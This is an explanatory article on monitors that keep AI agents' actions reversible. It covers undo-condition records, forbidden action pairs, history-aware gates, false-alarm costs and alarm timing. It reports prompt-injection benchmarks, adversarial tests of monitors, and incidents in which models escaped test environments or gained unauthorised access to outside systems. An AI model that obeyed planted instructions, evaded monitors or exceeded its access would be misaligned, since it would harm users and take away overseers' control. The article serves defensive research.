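When the agent deletes the first of the document's two copies, the monitor records that the agent can undo this deletion at any time, as long as the second copy exists. Deleting the second copy would leave nothing from which to restore either one, so the monitor refuses the second deletion.

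The record changes during a series of file moves. Suppose an agent is moving files from two folders, Monday and Tuesday, into a third called Archive.

| Proposed step | Effect on the record | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Move notes.txt from Monday to Archive | New entry: needs the file in Archive and access to both folders | Allow |
| 2. Move budget.txt from Monday to Archive | New entry of the same kind | Allow |
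| 3. Move notes.txt from Tuesday to Archive | Would replace the file that undoing step 1 needs | Refuse; the agent moves it as notes-2.txt instead |
| 4. Delete the empty Monday folder | Undoing steps 1 and 2 now begins with creating the folder again | Allow |
| 5. Permanently give up access to Archive | Would leave the agent unable to undo any of the moves | Refuse, unless an administrator agrees to take over the entries |

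An accurate check of single actions would also refuse step 3, because it destroys a file. The record is more useful for steps that seem to destroy nothing of value. Suppose an agent renames 300 photographs, saves the old names in a temporary file and later deletes that file while tidying up. Most temporary files are worthless, so a practical check would probably allow the deletion. The record would show that undoing the 300 renames depends on that file.

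The record should also include deadlines, for the same reason. In the earlier example, the agent deleted a file that the system would purge after 24 hours, then took 199 more actions over eight hours, each needing five minutes to undo. If the actions were evenly spaced and the agent had to undo them in reverse order, the monitor would refuse the 196th action, because after it the agent could no longer get back to the deletion within 24 hours. Copying the deleted file to a safe place would remove the deadline and let the agent continue.

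The record also needs a way to close entries, either when the agent undoes the change or when the principal accepts it as final. Otherwise the monitor would always block the deletion of old backups, because some change from years ago might still depend on them. A company that keeps backups for 90 days has in effect accepted older changes as final, so the record should close those entries.

Log entries can also be wrong. Waghmare and Sufi's specification requires a program to confirm that a saved copy exists before it treats an action as restorable, and to include a reference to that copy in the log. They point out that the copy may still be incomplete, or that someone outside may have already seen the change.

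### Ceilings and forbidden combinations

Simpler monitors keep a tally instead of a full record of undo conditions. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) describes a system that gives each session ceilings, including limits on the number of irreversible effects and the total damage the agent could do. A program outside the language model keeps the tally, so the agent can't reset it. When an agent hands work to another agent, the second inherits what the first has used and can't receive a higher ceiling. In one test with a limit of two transfers, the system refused the third.

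A limit on irreversible effects still depends on how each action is classified. If a permission system labels both deletions of the two-copy document "restorable", the count of irreversible effects stays at zero.

Muruaga's system also has a list of pairs of action types that it forbids within a single session. For example, an agent may be allowed to read confidential documents or send external email, but not both. If every forbidden outcome requires at least one listed pair, no sequence of permitted actions can produce such an outcome, because when the agent proposes the second action of a pair, the first is already in the history and the system refuses. This assumes that the list doesn't change during the session and that the system decides on one action at a time.

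It also assumes that the list is complete. The complete list blocked all 544 recorded test cases of data theft, but when Muruaga removed a single pair, 39.9% of the thefts succeeded. The lists were short, with three to nine pairs for each area of work and up to eight longer sequences.

The rules also stopped agents from completing some useful work. Muruaga ran agents on 949 combinations of an ordinary task and a planted instruction meant to divert the agent. With the rules in force, agents completed 13.9 percentage points fewer of the ordinary tasks if nobody could approve exceptions, and 8.6 points fewer if a simulated person could. The drop varied widely by type of task. With simulated approvals, the completion rate for office tasks fell from 96.2% to 86.7%, while the rate for travel bookings hardly changed.

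Forbidden pairs protect reversibility imprecisely, because they refer to types of action and not to particular files. In a separate test in which Muruaga inserted harmful calls directly, four harmful deletions succeeded because the list did not forbid reading and deleting in the same session. Adding that pair would have blocked them, but it would also stop an agent from deleting anything after reading anything. A record of undo conditions can be more precise, because it shows which deletion removes the means of undoing which change. But it takes far more work to build, and no published test has measured how well it works.

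### A history-aware gate on 2,158 recorded runs

The closest available test concerns disclosure, which nobody can undo. Waghmare and Sufi took 2,158 recorded runs of one model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from two public benchmarks and calculated where different rules would have paused the agent to ask a person. The agent did ordinary work in 1,209 of the runs, and in the other 949 the data it read contained planted hostile instructions.

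The history-aware gate tracks whether the agent has read any data in the session. If it has, the gate treats every later call that could send data out as irreversible, unless the destination is on an approved list. The researchers compared this gate with a rule that required confirmation for all writes but not for reads, and with another that required it only for the most severe actions. The planted instructions had achieved their goal in 47 runs, and the responsible action could be identified in 29 of them.

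| Rule | Harmful actions held, out of 29 | Requests for approval in 1,209 benign runs |
|---|---|---|
| Ask about severe actions only | 9 | 1,087 |
| Ask about writes | 18 | 1,895 |
| History-aware gate | 29 | 1,904 |
| History-aware gate, with web reading as an ordinary read | 18 | 1,891 |

The gate held 11 more harmful actions than the read/write rule and made only nine more requests in the benign runs, an increase of about 0.5%. But the last row shows that the whole gain came from how the gate classified web visits. Visiting a web page can send information to whoever runs the site, so the gate counts it as a possible disclosure. When Waghmare and Sufi classed it as ordinary reading, the gate held the same number of harmful actions as the read/write rule. A rule without memory that treated every web visit as irreversible would presumably also have held those 11, though it would have made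 requests for harmless visits too. An earlier version of their mapping, which treated every web visit that way, also held all 29 and made 1,911 requests, only seven more than the gate. Knowing the history therefore added very little for these runs.

The sample is also small. Even if the 29 runs were a random sample, a gate that missed 10% of such actions would have about a 5% chance of holding all of them. Waghmare and Sufi built the gate, and they chose the 29 runs according to whether they could trace the harm. Nobody answered the requests for approval, so the replay can't show whether people would have refused the harmful actions.

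Both the gate and the read/write rule would also have interrupted most of the work. Of the 770 benign runs in which the agent succeeded, only 119 (15%) would have finished under the gate without a request for approval.

### Models that judge the full history

Fixed rules can't determine whether a deletion fits what the user asked for, so several monitors use a language model to evaluate the next action based on the history.

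Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small model of this kind in *StepGuard*. On two benchmarks with planted instructions, placing it in front of an agent cut the attacks' average success rate by 77.3% and reduced useful work by 2.8 percentage points. The loss of useful work was larger on a third benchmark, which tests whether agents carry out openly harmful requests. There, the agent's score for harmful behaviour fell from 22.8 to 3.4, but the share of benign tasks it completed also fell, from 70.9% to 52.8%. Zheng and colleagues did not test long workflows, groups of agents or adversaries that adapt to the monitor.

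In *Reassembling Distributed Risk*, Dai, Ji and colleagues (2026) study harmful goals that become visible only over several turns of a conversation. Their method, ReDiR, condenses the history into a signal that influences the agent's own model before each action, rather than using a separate monitor. It therefore works only for a company with access to the model's internals. They tested it with three small open models on 365 harmful tasks.

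| Outcome | Without a defence | With ReDiR |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful tasks completed, all 365 | 48% to 66% | 0% to 8% |
| Harmful tasks completed, 295 tasks with unfamiliar tools | 41% to 63% | 0% to 7% |
| Benign tasks refused, out of 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Planted instructions that succeeded, on a different benchmark | 4% to 21% | 4% to 13% |

The second row is encouraging because Dai and colleagues had trained the method on only 55 tasks, all involving files. The last row shows a much smaller benefit for planted instructions, an attack the training did not cover. Finding no refusals in 50 tasks is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the true refusal rate could still be as high as about 6%.

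Neither study measured whether anyone could have undone the harm. A monitor that stopped every unauthorised email but let an agent delete both copies of a document might score well on all these benchmarks.

The classifier in Claude Code is one of the few such monitors with published results from real use. In the March 2026 evaluation, Anthropic ran it on 10,000 real tool calls by employees, and it wrongly blocked 0.4% of the benign ones. It also missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, though with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had consented to.

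This classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the results of those calls. Anthropic leaves the results out because they may contain hostile instructions, and because adding them along with the agent's own messages made the classifier worse at catching overreach. But the results are essential to a record of undo conditions, because a call to make a backup looks the same whether it succeeds or fails.

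AI control is the study of how to use AI systems safely even if they are working against their developers. Researchers in this field test monitors on the assumption that the agent is trying to evade them. This lets them study how a monitor performs in the worst case, which an error rate from ordinary traffic can't show. The safety company Apollo Research ran adversarial tests of the Claude Code classifier and found cases the classifier missed. Anthropic used those cases to improve it, and the miss rate on these tests fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic warns against reading the 7% as the miss rate on real traffic, since the cases were built to find failures.

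### What false alarms cost

Even a very low rate of false alarms adds up over a long task. If a monitor wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless steps and its errors are independent, the chance that it flags at least one step in a harmless 500-step task is

1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.39.

So it would flag 39% of harmless tasks. At the 0.4% false-alarm rate Anthropic measured, a harmless task with 500 checked calls would have two false alarms on average and an 87% chance of at least one. If errors cluster, for instance because the monitor misunderstands one unusual task throughout, they affect fewer tasks. If errors are independent, the monitor could wrongly flag only about one step in 50,000 to keep false alarms to at most 1% of harmless 500-step tasks.

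The damage from a false alarm depends on what happens next. When Anthropic's classifier blocks a call, the agent receives the refusal and looks for another way to proceed. The program stops and prompts the user only after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session. If every false alarm ended the task, long tasks would be almost impossible. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, an agent that did nothing wrong would still reach the limit of 20 after about 5,000 checked calls.

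A second difficulty arises because harmful tasks are rare. Suppose that one task in 10,000 is harmful, and that a monitor flags 90% of harmful tasks and 1% of harmless ones. Among a million tasks:

| | Number of tasks | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 100 | 90 |
| Harmless | 999,900 | 9,999 |

Only 90 of the 10,089 alarms, about 0.9%, are real. Raising detection to 100% would add ten real alarms. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.009%.

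A monitor with these figures would still be worth having if the average loss it prevents is more than about 112 times the cost of checking an alarm. If a check costs a few dollars, losing a database with years of work in it would easily exceed that threshold.

But this calculation assumes that people check the hundredth false alarm as carefully as the first. Anthropic's study of 1,053 paid testers suggests that they don't. Researchers replaced one of the permission requests each tester reviewed with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it only 13.6% of the time, and the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers weren't working on their own projects, and people may be more careful when their own data is at risk. Still, sending every alarm to a person can remove much of the protection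 the alarms were meant to provide.

Agents also produce too much for people to read. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) estimates that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read all their agents' output.

One remedy is to check in stages. If a slower second check cleared 99% of the false alarms above and kept 95% of the real ones, about 100 false and 86 real alarms would remain. Nearly half of the alarms would then be real, but overall detection would fall from 90% to about 86%. Anthropic's classifier has the same tradeoff. Its fast first stage wrongly flags 8.5% of benign calls and misses 6.6% of the overreaching ones. Together, the two stages wrongly flag 0.4% and miss 17%.

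Anthropic also monitors its own research and engineering agents in stages. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, in August 2026 a monitor checked every action before it ran, made more than a billion decisions, and blocked about one action in 47,000. Even if every block had been a mistake, a 500-step task would have had only about a 1% chance of being wrongly blocked at any step. The block rate doesn't show how many harmful actions the monitor let through.

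A second system reviews the agents' work afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review. About 50 of these reach a person. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* gives the flagged share as one or two transcripts per 1,000, which implies 50 to 100 million transcripts a week, of which people read about one in every one to two million. If one transcript in 10,000 were harmful, there would be at least 5,000 harmful transcripts a week, 100 times the number people read. Nobody has published the true rate, but the protection clearly depends mostly on the automated stages.

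A monitor that protects reversibility can save a copy and let the action proceed, which is less burdensome than asking a person. Waghmare and Sufi simulated this in their replay. Of 59 recorded additions to files, 15 met their conditions for saving a private copy first, and all 15 files could then be restored exactly. This removed 15 requests for approval, though only one of them was in a benign run. Saving copies would not help with disclosures or payments, but it replaces many false alarms about files with a small amount of extra storage.

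### When an alarm comes too late

An alarm prevents an irreversible loss only if

t_alarm + t_response < t_no return,

where t_alarm is the time at which the monitor raises the alarm, t_response is the time somebody needs to notice it, decide and act, and t_no return is the time of the point of no return. If a system keeps deleted files for 30 days, a review the next morning is early enough. The deletion at PocketOS took nine seconds, so only a monitor that checked the command before it ran could have prevented it.

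Many reviews happen only after the actions are complete. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for AI models and data. The disclosure prompted Anthropic to review its own past security tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* reports that the review found three cases in which a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. The transcripts contained evidence of the access, but this review took place after it had happened.

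Diario TI's *Cómo vigilan OpenAI, Anthropic y Google DeepMind a sus propios agentes* (2026), a comparison of how three laboratories monitor their agents, reports that these incidents occurred in traffic of which Anthropic reviewed only a 0.2% sample. However good the monitor was, it had only a one-in-500 chance of reading any given transcript there.

OpenAI replayed the Hugging Face incident with its current monitors and found that they would have raised an alarm more than 30 hours before the breach. That is ample time if somebody sees the alarm, but Diario TI reports that, outside OpenAI's most advanced training work, alerts reach the people responsible only during office hours. If an alert arrives at six on a Friday evening and somebody reads it at nine on Monday morning, 63 hours have passed, and a breach 30 hours after the alert would already have happened.

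Gaps in coverage have the same effect as a missed alarm. The research organisations METR and Redwood Research tested an earlier version of OpenAI's system and found that, between May and July, around 10% of the coding agent traffic that should have been monitored might have gone unreviewed. OpenAI says it has since fixed most of the problems they found. METR also reviewed Anthropic's August risk report and concluded that the risk was low mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and less because of the safeguards.

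False alarms also slow responses. If reviewers need ten minutes for each of the 10,089 alarms in the example above, they need about 1,680 hours, or a full week's work from 42 people. If that many alarms arrive every week and only 20 people are available, the backlog keeps growing and reviewers take longer to reach each real alarm.

Companies can also delay the point at which harm becomes irreversible instead of speeding up the review. For example, they can hold outgoing emails in a queue for an hour, have someone else publish the website changes an agent prepares, or keep backups that the agent can't delete. A review the next day can then still prevent the loss if the delay or backup lasts longer than the review and response combined.

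Each of these has limits. A one-day delay may be acceptable for a monthly invoice but not for an agent repairing a live service. Backups can't undo a disclosure. For actions that can't wait and can't be reversed, the monitor has to decide before the action runs, with whatever information it has then.

### Losses outside the record

Most trajectory monitors start a new record for each session. Muruaga lists this as a limit of *Bounded Agents*, which can't recognise a forbidden combination if its parts fall in different sessions. Ordinary work can cause the same problem. An agent that deletes one copy of a document on Monday and the other on Thursday leaves two harmless-looking records. To catch this, a monitor has to keep a record for each file or account that changed, and keep it open across sessions until somebody closes it.

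Records can also be split between agents. *OpenAgentFlow* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a shared record for agents from different suppliers. In its example, an accounting agent reads payroll data, a finance agent puts some of it into a budget report, and a sales agent sends the report to a customer. Each step looks normal to a monitor that follows only one agent. On a benchmark of 1,220 cases, the shared monitor caught 96.59% of unsafe actions and wrongly intervened in 1.96% of safe ones. At that rate, a 500-step task would produce about ten false alarms, if ordinary steps were as hard to judge as those in the benchmark. The system covers only actions that pass through it, so the record would miss anything an agent did to the same files by another route.

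A shared record also needs rules for effects that no single agent produces. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) warns that harmless quirks in individual agents may compound into results that nobody wants. A rule about forbidden pairs would miss such a result unless someone had foreseen it. In August 2026, Anthropic's busiest internal platform had about 30,000 agents running at once. Mint reports that Anthropic's monitoring is also meant to catch behaviour that develops gradually across several agents, but the company's published figures don't include a detection rate for this.

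Catching harm from even a complete record of every agent's actions requires a correct model of the systems they act on. Regularly testing that backups can be restored can find some errors in that model, but not all. A test before Grigorev's accident would have succeeded, because the snapshots existed until deleting the database removed them too.

Other people's actions can also make entries in the record wrong. The monitor can detect a colleague's later edit to a file or database by comparing the current version with the one the agent left. But it can't detect whether a stranger has read a page that the agent published by mistake, or whether a customer has made plans based on a wrong price. The record may therefore still list a change as reversible when it no longer is.
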